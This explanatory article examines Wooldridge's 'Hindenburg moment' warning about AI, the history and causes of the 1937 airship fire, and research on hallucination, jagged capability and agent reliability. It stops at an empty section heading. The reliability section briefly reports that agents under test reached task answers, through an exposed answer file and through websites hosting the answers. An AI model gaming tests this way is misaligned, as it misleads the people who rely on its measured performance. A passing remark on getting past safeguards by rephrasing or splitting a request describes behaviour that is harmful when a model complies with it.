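# Michael Wooldridge's warning of a "Hindenburg moment" for AI

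## What did Wooldridge warn of?

Michael Wooldridge, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of Oxford, warned in February 2026 that the rush to sell AI could lead to a disaster bad enough to turn the world against the technology. He compared such a disaster to that of the Hindenburg, a German passenger airship full of hydrogen that burst into flames in front of film cameras while landing in New Jersey in 1937. Wooldridge told The Guardian, a British newspaper, that the fire "destroyed global interest in airships" and that "a similar moment is a real risk for AI". The quotations come from Landymore's *Oxford Researcher Warns That AI Is Heading for a Hindenburg-Style Disaster*, an article on the technology site Futurism. A Hindenburg moment is a single public disaster after which people, investors or governments abandon a technology.

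Wooldridge spoke to the newspaper on the eve of his Michael Faraday Prize Lecture, a public lecture at the Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences. He gave the lecture, titled "This is not the AI we were promised", on 18 February. On 10 March he repeated the warning on Radio New Zealand's programme Nine to Noon. RNZ's *Oxford professor's AI disaster warning* (2026) briefly summarises the case.

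RNZ attributes the disaster argument to the lecture, which is probably a little inaccurate. The Royal Society's advance notice, *Michael Faraday Prize Lecture*, said the lecture would explain how today's AI works and why it behaves so strangely. Wooldridge's own college reported afterwards, in Hertford College's *Professor Michael Wooldridge delivers Faraday Prize Lecture at Royal Society* (2026), that he had told several hundred people the talk was not a critique of AI. Neither account mentions airships or a coming disaster, though the college's report is brief and the subject may well have come up. The closest the report comes to a warning is Wooldridge's conclusion that learning to deploy these systems safely and effectively is among the most important technological challenges of the time.

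### Wooldridge's career

Wooldridge started a PhD in 1989 and has worked in AI ever since, including through several periods when the field was less fashionable. Academia Europaea's *Michael Wooldridge* lists a lectureship at Manchester Metropolitan University in 1992, then a year as a software architect in industry, a spell at Queen Mary & Westfield College in London, and twelve years as a professor at Liverpool. In 2012 he moved to Oxford, where he is now Ashall Professor of the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence.

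Among researchers, Wooldridge is known for his work on multi-agent systems, a field he helped to found. The University of Oxford's *Michael Wooldridge Receives Faraday Prize from Royal Society* explains that the field concerns AI programs that act on a person's behalf and may have to deal with other such programs. According to the Royal Academy of Engineering's *Professor Michael Wooldridge FREng*, specialists regard his article "Intelligent agents: Theory and practice" as the field's defining publication. Much of this work draws on game theory, the mathematics of choices among parties whose interests differ. His most recent popular book, according to Hertford College, is *Life Lessons from Game Theory*. This background is relevant because his warning begins with competition between companies.

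He is also one of Britain's better-known explainers of AI. In 2023 he gave the Royal Institution's Christmas Lectures on BBC television and became specialist adviser to a House of Lords inquiry into large language models. He has also written two popular introductions to AI. The Faraday Prize rewards this kind of work, and he was the first computer scientist to win it in its forty-year history. In May 2026, after the warning, the Royal Society elected him a Fellow. He said in the University of Oxford's *12 Oxford Scientists Elected Fellows of the Royal Society* (2026) that the honour also recognised multi-agent systems as a field.

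Wooldridge has spent his career building up AI and has no evident wish to see it fail. His expertise bears directly on how AI systems behave and how competitors respond to one another, but much less on how the public reacts to a catastrophe, which is a question for historians and people who study public opinion.

### Three terms

Most of Wooldridge's complaints concern *large language models*, the AI systems underlying chatbots such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini. Developers train these models on huge quantities of text to predict the next piece of text. With further training, the models can answer questions, write computer code or hold a conversation, but they still generate their answers from learned probabilities. According to RNZ, Wooldridge believes this is why the same system can give a highly accurate answer one moment and a completely fabricated one the next.

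An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks with many steps using software, websites or other tools. A chatbot might suggest a flight, while an agent could book it on the airline's site. The word predates current products, as the name of Wooldridge's field shows, but most of today's agents have a large language model at their core.

*Safeguards* are the training, filters and rules that developers use to stop an AI system from giving harmful output. For example, a developer may train a model to refuse requests for help with a weapon, then run a second program that checks the model's answers before the user sees them. Landymore's article uses another common term, "guardrails".

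### The disasters he imagined

Wooldridge gave three examples of what might go wrong. Landymore's article and RNZ's summary both include a software update that makes self-driving cars deadly. RNZ adds an AI-driven breach of the systems that airlines depend on, and Landymore adds the collapse of a major company after a bad decision driven by AI. Each example is only a phrase long, with no account of how events would unfold, so it is fairer to treat them as illustrations than as forecasts.

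The three scenarios also differ more than they first appear to, and only the faulty car update bears much resemblance to the Hindenburg disaster. The update is a defect in a product, which the manufacturer itself would send to many cars at once. A breach of airline systems suggests an attacker, in which case the AI might be working just as the attacker intended. The company's collapse might kill nobody, and managers who trusted the AI too much could be as much to blame as the AI itself.

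### The argument in four steps

The reasoning behind the warning is spread over a handful of remarks. Put in order, it goes like this:

1. Competition makes companies release AI systems before they have tested them well.
2. These systems fail in ways that nobody can predict, and their safeguards are weak.
3. People and organisations now use AI so widely that a failure could be very large and very public.
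4. A failure of that kind could end confidence in AI as a whole.

Wooldridge called the first step "the classic technology scenario", in which developers have not tested a promising invention thoroughly enough but face "unbearable" pressure to sell it. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) also write in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts, that the pace of development can push companies to put speed ahead of managing risk. This pressure does not by itself establish the first step, because companies must also give in to it and cut back on the tests that matter.

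Slower companies might still miss dangerous faults, although the complaint about haste implies that they would catch them. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict its usefulness or risks in the real world. If that is right, a company could resist commercial pressure, test for another six months, and still release a system with a serious flaw. Haste would make the problem worse but would not be its only cause.

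A good deal of evidence supports the second step. Bengio and colleagues reviewed evidence published before December 2025 and found that leading systems did well on some difficult tasks but failed at others that look simpler, such as counting the objects in a picture. This unevenness makes failures hard to foresee. They judged that current techniques could lower the failure rate, but not to the level that many high-stakes uses require. Safeguards had improved, but users could still sometimes get harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller parts.

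Wooldridge also objected to companies presenting AI as human, which he called "a very dangerous path to take", since in his view the systems are "just glorified spreadsheets". He would prefer something closer to the computer in an early episode of *Star Trek*, which answered a question by saying it had "insufficient data". Instead, he told The Guardian, people get "an overconfident AI". This overconfidence strengthens the second step of his argument, because users may act on a wrong answer that is fluent and confident, whereas they would look elsewhere if they saw that the tool had no answer.

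Landymore extends the point to chatbots that flatter troubled users and feed their delusions, and suggests that these conversations are AI's real equivalent of the Hindenburg's hydrogen. It is hard to tell from the article how much of this is Wooldridge's view. Such harm reaches people one at a time, in private, so it fits awkwardly into an argument about a single spectacular event.

The third step is mostly implicit in what Wooldridge said, but his examples depend on it because a faulty update is a catastrophe only if the cars are on the road. Bengio and colleagues estimate that 700 million or more people use leading AI systems every week. They add that agents increase the risk because they act on their own, leaving people less time to intervene before a mistake does damage. Wide use makes a large failure more likely and more visible, but it also gives hundreds of millions of people a reason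 to keep using AI afterwards. By contrast, the Hindenburg carried dozens of passengers at a time, and few people had to change their daily habits when it was gone.

The fourth step is the hardest to accept because it requires several things to happen in turn. People must first lose faith in the system that failed. Their distrust must then spread to systems that had no part in the accident, an effect that can be called trust spillover. For example, if a self-driving car kills its passengers, people must conclude that a program for drafting letters is unsafe too. Finally, the distrust must be strong and lasting enough to change what people buy, what investors fund or what governments allow. This last stage does not follow automatically, since polls often find that people use things they say they distrust.

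The sources also differ on how far confidence would have to fall. Bengio and colleagues say only that misuse, malfunctions and disruption can "erode trust and impede adoption". According to RNZ, Wooldridge argues that a disaster could permanently damage public trust and stifle interest in AI. His airship comparison implies a more severe outcome, since he described the airship after 1937 as "a dead technology". An AI industry that grew more slowly, under stricter rules and with warier customers, would fit the first description and possibly the second, but not the third.

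### Two claims in one warning

The first three steps lead to the claim that a major AI disaster is plausible. The fourth adds that such a disaster could put an end to AI. A person can consistently accept the first claim and reject the second, though the two are easy to confuse, especially when the comparison is to a burning airship. Cars, ships and aircraft have all killed many people and are still in use.

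Wooldridge seems more confident in the first claim than the second. RNZ reports that he expects one of these disasters to happen, because of the commercial rush to get AI products to market. That is RNZ's paraphrase, and it is stronger than the phrase Landymore quotes, "real risk". The second claim is more tentative in both accounts: a disaster *could* permanently damage trust, and a Hindenburg moment *might* come.

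The chance of a Hindenburg moment is the chance of a large public disaster multiplied by the chance that people would abandon AI if one occurred. To use invented numbers, if a disaster is 90% likely and would lead people to abandon AI in 5% of cases, the chance of a Hindenburg moment is 4.5%. Someone who also put the disaster at 90% but put abandonment at 50% would get 45%. Once a disaster looks likely, nearly all the remaining disagreement is about how the public would react.

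AI may have many disasters, any of which could make the public abandon it. If there were ten, each with an independent 5% chance of doing so, the total chance would be about 40%. But the chances may not be independent. If the public keeps using AI through three disasters, that is some evidence that it will keep using it through a fourth. Each disaster could also reduce trust a little, so that a later, smaller accident makes people give up AI when the first did not. Wooldridge's analogy doesn't help decide between these possibilities, because it is about a single fire.

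The two claims also need different evidence. Engineers can examine how AI systems fail, and researchers can study how competition affects testing, before any disaster happens. Whether a disaster would end AI depends on how people react to a shock, and the best guide to that is how they reacted to earlier ones. Wooldridge offered the airship as a precedent.

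## Did the Hindenburg fire really end the airship?

Wooldridge told The Guardian that airships were "a dead technology from that point on", meaning from the Hindenburg fire on 6 May 1937. This is almost exactly right for long-distance passenger travel, because no airline has carried people across an ocean by airship since that week. But he also implied that the fire was the reason, and the evidence for that is much weaker.

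### What happened at Lakehurst

The Hindenburg was a rigid airship, meaning a metal frame gave the hull its shape. Separate bags of gas, called cells, hung inside. It was about 800 feet long and held 7 million cubic feet of hydrogen. The aviation historian Dan Grossman follows its last flight almost minute by minute in *The Hindenburg Disaster*. The airship left Frankfurt on the evening of 3 May with 36 passengers and 61 officers, crew and trainees.

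The airship was due at the naval air station in Lakehurst, New Jersey, at six in the morning on 6 May, but headwinds slowed the crossing and it arrived after four in the afternoon, in bad weather. Captain Max Pruss took it back out over the coast to wait. Soon after seven, the station's commander urged him to make the "earliest possible landing", and Pruss came in to land.

The tail was too heavy on the approach. The crew let hydrogen out of the forward cells, dropped 1,100 kilograms of water from the stern and sent six men to the bow, but the tail stayed low. When the wind shifted, Pruss was already close to the mooring mast, so he made a tight S-shaped turn to line up again. At 7:21 the crew dropped the landing ropes from about 180 feet.

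A few minutes later, a man in the ground crew saw the fabric near the tail flutter, as if gas were pushing on it from inside. At 7:25 flames appeared. Most witnesses thought they started near the upper fin. The tail sank, the nose rose, and a jet of fire shot out of the bow, where twelve men were stationed. The fire consumed the whole ship in 32 seconds by Grossman's count.

The fire killed 13 passengers, 22 crew and one man on the ground. The other 62 people aboard survived, most of them because they happened to be near a window or another way out.

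### The gas and the spark

The United States and Germany each held an inquiry into the fire. Knight (1938) compared the two reports for the US Bureau of Air Commerce in *A Comparative Digest of the Investigations and Findings* and found them similar on nearly every point. Both boards concluded that hydrogen had leaked from around cells 4 and 5, near the tail, and mixed with air under the outer cover, and both thought static electricity had probably lit the mixture.

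They differed over the kind of discharge. The Americans favoured a brush discharge, the faint glow of leaking charge that sailors call St Elmo's fire. The Germans thought a spark more likely. In their account, rain had left wet patches on the outer cover. When the landing ropes touched the ground, charge could flow quickly between the metal frame and the earth, but much more slowly to or from the wet fabric. The voltage between the frame and the fabric could then grow until a spark jumped the gap.

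Nobody proved either version. In its *Hindenburg Accident Report*, the German Investigation Commission admitted that it had no certain proof of any explanation, and it only conjectured that a snapped wire had torn the gas cell. Neither inquiry found evidence of sabotage, though the Germans would not rule it out.

In 2021 Konstantinos Giapis, a chemical engineer at Caltech, tested the German theory for a television documentary. He stretched painted cotton over an aluminium frame, charged the fabric and connected the frame to the ground, but nothing happened. When he then sprayed the fabric with water, powerful sparks began jumping from it to the frame within moments.

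Giapis found that even a dry rope would ground the frame in 10 to 15 seconds. This did not support the German commissioners' view that the fire started four minutes after the ropes were dropped because the ropes conducted only once they were damp. He proposed instead that the grounded frame and the charged cover had acted as a capacitor, a device that stores charge, and calculated that one of this size would take about four minutes to charge.

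### The case against the paint

Addison Bain, a retired NASA scientist, argued that hydrogen was not to blame. He analysed surviving scraps of the outer cover in the 1990s and concluded that an electrical discharge had ignited its lacquers and metal-based paints. His moral was "Don't paint your airship with rocket fuel." He pointed out that hydrogen burns with an almost invisible flame, yet witnesses saw a bright one, and that the ship stayed level for some seconds after it caught fire. APS News' *One Man's Crusade to Exonerate Hydrogen for Hindenburg Disaster* (2000) reported his argument with approval and withdrew an earlier article that had blamed the gas.

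In reply, Dessler, Overs and Appleby made copies of the airship's cover and burned them. *The Hindenburg Fire* (2005) reports that fabric painted like the top of the airship took 68 seconds to burn 10 centimetres. At that speed, a fire would need nearly 38 hours to travel the 200 metres from the fin to the nose. Plain cotton burned more than twice as fast, so the paint, if it had any effect, slowed the flames. The paper attributes the bright flame to burning hydrogen, which set the fabric alight and made the material around it glow like the mantle in a gas lamp.

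The paint would also have been very hard to light. Dessler (2004), in *The Hindenburg Hydrogen Fire*, calculated that a spark from one panel of the cover carried at most 0.01 joules, but igniting the damp paint would take about 23 joules. Lightning had struck the Hindenburg several times before and burned holes in the cover without starting a fire. The source of the spark is still debated, but the case that hydrogen fed the fire is very strong.

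### Haste or a known hazard?

The cause of the Hindenburg disaster was hydrogen, which everyone involved knew was flammable. If the paint had been to blame, the disaster would have come from a hidden flaw that better testing might have caught.

The airship had also had plenty of testing. According to the German commissioners, it made a large number of trial flights and then 55 more flights in 1936, crossing the ocean 34 times and carrying about 2,800 passengers without an accident. Inspectors examined it again before the 1937 season. Another six months of ordinary flying would probably have taught its operators very little.

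The evidence of haste is stronger for the landing itself. Grossman has said that the Germans had careful procedures for flying airships and that "many of those were ignored". Smithsonian Magazine quotes him alongside Jason Harris, a pilot trained in accident investigation, who thought the crew were probably under stress. They were late, wanted to land quickly, and had a full load of passengers booked for the return flight.

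Some experts blame the sharp final turn, which could have snapped a wire that cut a gas cell. But the crew were already struggling with a heavy tail before the turn. If escaping gas had made the tail heavy, the leak began before the turn, which counts against at least the simple form of this theory.

The German commissioners called the landing completely normal, but they had a stake in the finding. They included Hugo Eckener, who led the Zeppelin company, and Ludwig Dürr, who had designed the airship.

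Eckener had wanted to fill the Hindenburg with helium, which does not burn. Hydrogen provides only about 7 percent more lift, according to the National Research Council's *The Impact of Selling the Federal Helium Reserve* (2000). But the United States had almost all the world's helium. A 1927 law effectively banned its export, according to Takshashila Institution's *US helium export ban and the Hindenburg disaster* (2025). Eckener could not get helium, so he went back to hydrogen.

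The company then managed the danger with rules and training, which worked for a long time. Commercial zeppelins had carried passengers for about thirty years without injuring any of them. Even so, Grossman concludes that "you can never safely operate a flying bomb".

So the disaster was mainly due to a known hazard that the operators accepted because another country controlled the safer gas, though haste on the day may also have contributed. This doesn't fit well with Wooldridge's picture of an invention that companies rush to market half tested. The R101, a British airship, fits it better. It set out for India in October 1930 after a single trial flight with a newly lengthened hull. The air minister, who was aboard, wanted to be back in time for a conference in London. But the pressure was political rather than commercial, since the government had built the ship.

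### The losses before 1937

The R101 crashed in northern France on its first night out, killing 48 people, and Britain gave up building large airships. In April 1933 the US Navy's Akron came down in the sea off New Jersey, and 73 of the 76 men aboard died, twice as many people as the Hindenburg fire would kill. Its sister ship, the Macon, was lost off California in February 1935. Only two men died, but the navy never built another rigid airship.

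Both American ships used helium and were still lost, so a safer gas would have removed the risk of a hydrogen fire but not the other dangers. "They are big, unwieldy and difficult to manage," Grossman says of airships in Live Science's *What Really Caused the Hindenburg Disaster?*. They are also vulnerable to wind, and fragile because they have to be light.

By the spring of 1937, before the Hindenburg burned, two of the three countries with the most experience of large airships had already stopped building them. Only Germany still ran a passenger service. Its backers had some reason for optimism, since the Hindenburg had just completed a full season on the Atlantic, but the service depended entirely on one company and two ships.

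### A year of argument over helium

The Zeppelin company and the American government remained interested in airships after the Hindenburg fire, which suggests that the fire alone did not end the airship.

On 25 May 1937, nineteen days after the fire, President Roosevelt sent Congress a proposal to let the government sell helium abroad for commercial airships. Five cabinet secretaries, including Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, had drawn it up and gave "safeguarding the lives of passengers on airships" as one of their reasons. Roosevelt (1937), in *Recommendation on a Policy for Helium Export*, endorsed the plan as sound national policy.

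The sale nearly went through. The board that controlled exports of military goods approved it in November, according to Time magazine, and the company received its export licence in February 1938. The helium was for LZ 130, a sister ship of the Hindenburg that the company was finishing in Germany. New Zealand Herald's *GERMAN ZEPPELIN* (1938) put the amount at 18 million cubic feet, enough to fill such a ship more than twice. Time reported that a German freighter went to Houston with 486 empty steel cylinders to collect the first instalment.

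Then officials could not agree on a contract that would guarantee the gas stayed out of military use. Dominion's *EXPORT OF HELIUM* (1938) reported in late March that no helium had been shipped. By then Germany had annexed Austria, and Ickes had turned against the sale. Most of the administration still wanted it to go ahead, according to *1938 Helium Controversy* (2018), a post on a radio history blog. But the law required all six members of a board to agree, and Ickes refused.

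On 11 May 1938 the White House announced that Roosevelt had no power to overrule him. Eckener, who had travelled to the United States to plead for helium, said the decision meant "the death sentence" for commercial airships, as quoted in the Wairarapa Times-Age's *HELIUM SUPPLIES* (1938). He had been lobbying for the sale, so he had every reason to exaggerate the effect of the refusal. Even so, the world's leading airship operator plainly believed, a year after Lakehurst, that the business was still alive.

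The company was also still planning another ship, LZ 131. According to an article from the time, reproduced by the film project *The Zeppelin Reborn*, it would carry 70 passengers across the North Atlantic, and its builders expected to finish it in late 1939.

The fire and the refusal to sell helium together damaged the airship business. Before Lakehurst, the company flew passengers on hydrogen and didn't need American permission for its gas supply. Afterwards, Eckener saw no way to continue the service without helium, which gave Ickes a veto over the whole business. Ickes used it because of Hitler's foreign policy. Less than three weeks after the fire, he had signed the recommendation to sell helium, so he can't have thought that the fire had finished the airship.

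### Aeroplanes and the war

Grossman regards all this as secondary, because he thinks the Hindenburg "was obsolete before it ever flew". Pan American Airways made the first scheduled flight across the Pacific in November 1935, more than three months before the Hindenburg's maiden flight. The aeroplane, a flying boat called the China Clipper, flew a route that included a 2,400-mile leg from San Francisco to Honolulu, longer than the one needed to cross the North Atlantic. Pan American stayed out of the Atlantic for political reasons, because Britain refused it landing rights until a British aeroplane could make the same journey.

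The airship was not quite "obsolete" in 1936. The China Clipper's first Pacific crossing carried mail, and Pan American took no paying passengers over that ocean until October 1936. During its two seasons of service, the Hindenburg was the fastest way for a passenger to cross the Atlantic. It took about half as long as the best ocean liner and had a dining room and a smoking room. But it cruised at only about 80 miles an hour and needed a large crew, a huge hangar and many people on the ground to catch its ropes. Aeroplanes were improving quickly. Pan American began carrying passengers across the Atlantic in the summer of 1939, and by the late 1940s airliners could make the trip in less than a day.

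War broke out that September and would have stopped a German passenger service to New York whatever gas the airships used. It also removed any military case for keeping airships, because fighters could easily catch them, as Tom Crouch, a Smithsonian historian, told Smithsonian Magazine.

### What became of the airships

The clearest direct effect of the fire was that the owners of Germany's other passenger airship, the Graf Zeppelin, retired it at once. It was on its way home from Brazil when the Hindenburg burned. It landed two days later and never carried a paying passenger again, although it had flown more than a million miles without hurting a passenger.

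LZ 130, named Graf Zeppelin II, first flew in September 1938. Without American helium, the company filled it with hydrogen after all, but sold no tickets. In 1939 the Germans flew it along the British coast to investigate Britain's new radar stations. In 1940 they broke up both Graf Zeppelins and used the metal for military aircraft.

Airships stayed in use after the fire, but on a smaller scale and without a revival of passenger travel across oceans. During the Second World War, the US Navy flew more than a hundred blimps, which are airships without a rigid frame, to hunt for submarines and escort convoys. They used helium, and the navy kept some in service until 1962. Since 2001, a German company has sold sightseeing flights in a modern helium Zeppelin. In California, a firm backed by the Google co-founder Sergey Brin has been test-flying Pathfinder 1, a rigid helium prototype about 124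 metres long.

### What film and radio added

The fire is usually said to have mattered because people saw it. Live Science's *Hindenburg Crash* calls it the first massive technological disaster caught on film. No cameras were nearby when the Akron went down at sea or the R101 crashed at night, but four newsreel crews were waiting for the Hindenburg at Lakehurst. Herbert Morrison, a Chicago radio reporter, was recording a commentary, and listeners heard his cry of "Oh, the humanity!" the next day. Editors later added his voice to the film, so many people now remember the two as a single broadcast.

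The pictures surely explain why the Hindenburg is famous and the Akron is not, but it is much less clear that they decided the airship's future. Britain and the US Navy gave up on large airships after crashes that nobody filmed. The fire did end passenger flights in Germany, but cinemas there did not show the newsreels until after the war. Millions of Americans watched them, yet within three weeks the US cabinet proposed to help the Zeppelin company start again.

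The film's effect on passengers is harder to judge, because no airline offered them another airship crossing. It may have frightened most of them off for good, or a switch to helium might have won them back within a season or two.

### How much the fire explains

If Pruss had landed safely, the Hindenburg would probably have kept flying with hydrogen through 1937 and 1938, and LZ 130 would have joined it without waiting for Ickes to approve helium. By the summer of 1939 both would have been competing with Pan American's flying boats, and in September the war would have grounded them. By this reckoning, the fire ended passenger airship service a little over two years early.

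The American experience suggests that a longer run of safe and profitable flights would not have encouraged anyone to try again after 1945. The United States had plenty of helium, an industry that had built the Akron and the Macon, and a navy that kept flying blimps for a quarter of a century after the Hindenburg fire. Yet no American company launched a passenger airship across the ocean. Memories of Lakehurst may have put some investors off, but after the war they could buy airliners that made the same journey several times faster.

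## Why do AI systems fail in ways that are hard to predict?

In his Faraday lecture, Wooldridge contrasted large language models with an older approach he called "algorithmic intelligence". According to Hertford College, he meant computing a precise, reliable answer to a well-defined problem. For example, given a map with the length of every road, a route planner finds the shortest way between any two towns. Large language models match patterns in text instead, and Wooldridge called the results "quite marvellously weird". According to the Royal Society's notice for the lecture, these systems can't tell what is true, are "hopelessly inconsistent" and have no sense of the limits of their knowledge.

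Unpredictable failures matter for Wooldridge's warning because engineers can guard against a fault they foresee. The Zeppelin company knew that hydrogen burned and wrote its rules accordingly. Knowing which rules to write is much harder if nobody can predict where a language model will go wrong.

### How a false answer comes out fluent

A language model gives every possible next word a probability based on the text so far. (Strictly, these are tokens, which may be only part of a word.) The software picks one of the more likely words, adds it to the text and repeats. The table shows two cases with invented numbers and an invented village.

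| Text so far | Likeliest next word | Second | Third | All others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is … | Paris, 97% | a, 1% | the, 1% | 1% |
| The village hall at Nether Marrow opened in … | 1924, 12% | 1911, 11% | 1932, 10% | 67% |

A user who asks both questions may read that the capital of France is Paris and that the hall opened in 1924. The two answers look equally certain because the user never sees the 97% or the 12%. If the user asks again, the year may change to 1911. The system is still working normally, since many village halls did open in those years and either date is plausible. Wooldridge, quoted by the Swiss business school IMD, said that AI is "trying to produce the most plausible-sounding answer".

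Researchers call a plausible falsehood of this kind a *hallucination*. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked a leading open-source model for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

Wooldridge's description fits a model that has had only its first round of training better than it fits a finished product, which can often search the web or work through a problem before answering. *The System Hallucination Scale* cites evidence that larger models can estimate fairly well how likely they are to be right, at least on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. Yet they often answer even when that likelihood is low.

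### Why guessing pays

Part of the answer lies in the first round of training, called pretraining. Kalai and colleagues proved that it would produce some falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text were true. Their proof turns writing into a sorting problem. Take a pile of statements, half true and half false, and call a statement "valid" if the model gives it more than a certain probability. A model that sorts the pile badly must also generate errors:

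rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes − two corrections

One correction is small when a question has far more wrong answers than right ones. A person's birthday, for example, has 364 wrong dates and one right one. The other correction is small when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in its training text, which pretraining encourages. The result doesn't depend on predicting one word at a time, so it would also apply to other ways of modelling text.

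A model can learn to tell correct spelling from incorrect because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow none. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It will rarely get a national capital wrong, because each one appears thousands of times in that text.

Later training could teach the model to say "I don't know", but the usual way of marking tests discourages it. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank, so guessing a birthday, with a 1-in-365 chance of being right, scores better on average than leaving the answer blank. Kalai and colleagues looked at ten popular tests and found that nine gave no credit for admitting uncertainty.

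OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) shows the effect with two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% of the questions right and 75% wrong, and declined to answer 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined to answer 52%. The older model would rank first on accuracy, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers.

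The remedy, long used in school exams, is to take marks off for mistakes. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses three, a model with probability *p* of being right scores an average of *p* − 3(1 − *p*) points by answering. That is above zero only when *p* is more than 75%. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tried this on four leading models with 4,326 SimpleQA questions. They also tested a precaution in which the model answers twice and withholds its answer if the two conflict.

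Under ordinary marking, the precaution cut GPT-5's correct answers from 49% to 42%. Judging by the published scores, its wrong answers fell from about 44% to about 14%. Most users would accept slightly fewer correct answers in exchange for far fewer wrong ones, but a developer trying to maximize accuracy would not. When the researchers stated the marking scheme in the question, the precaution raised the scores of all four models. Without the precaution, all four scored below zero when the scheme deducted three or nine points for a mistake, which is worse than if they had answered "I don't know" every time.

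Most of the team worked at OpenAI, which benefits if hallucination is attributed to the industry's exams rather than to its products. Another cause is that developers train models on people's choices between answers, and according to *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025), people often prefer a confident answer to a hedged one.

Models have improved since those experiments. The firm Artificial Analysis tests their specialist knowledge and deducts points for wrong answers. When the test launched, only four of 40 models scored above zero, as The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reported, and the best got 13 out of 100. By November 2026 the best score was 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, even though the firm had removed the easiest questions.

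The firm also publishes a hallucination rate, which is how often a model gives a wrong answer, rather than a partial one or none, when it fails to get a question right. The lowest rate of any model fell from 17% in April to 4% in November. So the complaint that these systems have no sense of their limits is out of date for some models, at least on factual questions. But a version of Gemini 4 had the 4% rate, while the most accurate model was Claude Fable 5.1, with 68% of answers correct. A buyer who picks the most accurate model may therefore not get the one that best recognises when it doesn't know the answer.

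### Uneven capability

People routinely infer one ability from another. They assume, for example, that someone who can prove a theorem can also count the letters in a word. This inference works for people because human abilities tend to occur together, but it fails for language models, whose abilities follow a different pattern. Researchers call this uneven capability "jagged". *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (2026) points out that the idea is centred on humans, because AI looks jagged when people measure it against themselves.

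Letter counting shows how odd the gaps in a model's abilities can be. In 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 how many Ds there are in DEEPSEEK, and in ten trials it answered "2" or "3". The model receives the word as chunks such as D, EEP, SEE and K rather than as single letters. A related model that spells words out before answering got it right. Once researchers know the cause of such a failure, it makes sense and they can often fix it, but they usually learn the cause only after the model has failed.

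*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a field experiment in which AI made management consultants much better at some realistic tasks and worse at others that looked similar. A consultant who had seen AI help with the first kind of task would have had little reason to distrust it on the second.

*Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) looked for the cause of these failures in an artificial task whose designers knew exactly which intermediate result a network needed to reach the final answer. Networks trained on the final answer alone learned a patchy version of the intermediate step, which explained some of their failures but not all. Researchers rarely know what the intermediate steps are in a commercial model, so they can't check for this patchiness in the same way.

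### Why a good test score doesn't settle it

A test score is an average, so it is little help in predicting which tasks an AI system will fail. Suppose two agents each succeed 90% of the time. One always fails on the same tenth of tasks, such as those involving foreign currencies, so its owner can send those to a person. The other is harder to manage, despite having the same score, because it fails at random on one attempt in ten, whatever the task.

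Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this difference in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They gave 15 models two sets of tasks, one of general research and one of airline customer service, and ran each task five times. They also reworded the instructions, broke some of the tools and asked the agents how confident they were. For a task with success rate *p*, their consistency score is (2*p* − 1)². It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. The first agent above would score 1 and the second 0.64.

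Over two years of new models, accuracy rose steeply but reliability improved only a little. In the Princeton team's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, accuracy ranges from 17% for the weakest agent to 80% for the strongest, while overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. The scoring partly explains this contrast, because an agent that fails at everything counts as perfectly consistent. The newest models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are no longer the latest.

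The results on confidence bear more directly on Wooldridge's claim. Recent agents are better *calibrated*, meaning that when they report 80% confidence, they succeed closer to 80% of the time. But a forecaster who announces a 70% chance of rain every morning, in a town where it rains on 70% of days, is perfectly calibrated and still doesn't help anyone tell which days will be wet. So the researchers also measured how often an agent had reported more confidence on a task it completed than on one it failed. A coin toss would score 0.5. The 15 agents scored between 0.54 and 0.75, and the most accurate of them scored 0.54, so its owner could predict roughly how many tasks it would fail but had little idea which ones.

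Tests are also limited by their size. The general research set had 165 tasks. Passing all of them would show, with 95% confidence, only that an agent fails on fewer than about 1.8% of similar tasks. Rabanser and colleagues mention that American aviation regulators aim for no more than one catastrophic error in a billion flight hours, a far lower rate than any ordinary test of an AI agent could confirm.

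The tests can be faulty too. Other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 original airline tasks. The Princeton team found that its agents could reach the answers to the research tasks, in one case because a file containing them was in a folder the agents could open. Some agents went directly to websites that hosted the answers.

### Fifty steps in a row

Small error rates matter more when an agent takes many steps in sequence. Suppose it gets each step right 98% of the time, a task takes 50 steps, and one uncorrected mistake ruins the result. If the steps are independent, the chance that all of them succeed is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36%. With 100 steps, the chance falls to about 13%.

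Now suppose that something checks each step, and that the agent successfully corrects every mistake the check finds.

| Share of mistakes caught | Remaining error per step | Chance that all 50 steps succeed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 36% |
| Half | 1% | 61% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 90% |
| 99% | 0.02% | 99% |

The agent is no better in the last row than in the first. The improvement comes entirely from checking, so it can be a mistake to judge a long task by the model's raw error rate.

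The steps are seldom independent. Mistakes often cluster in tasks that a model has misunderstood from the start, leaving other tasks with none, so the chance of a perfect run is usually better than 36%. But clustering also makes checking harder, because a model that reviews its own work may repeat the misunderstanding and approve the mistake.

Actual agents have performed more like the lower rows of the table than the top one. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) noted that in 2025 leading systems could finish some software tasks that take a programmer several hours. By December 2026 the best public models often finished tasks that take a skilled person a day or more. If such a task has 500 steps and an agent completes it half the time, the agent makes an error it fails to correct on only about 0.14% of steps. Errors are easier to correct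 in software because an agent can run the program, read the error message and try again.

### Where a checker supplies the exactness

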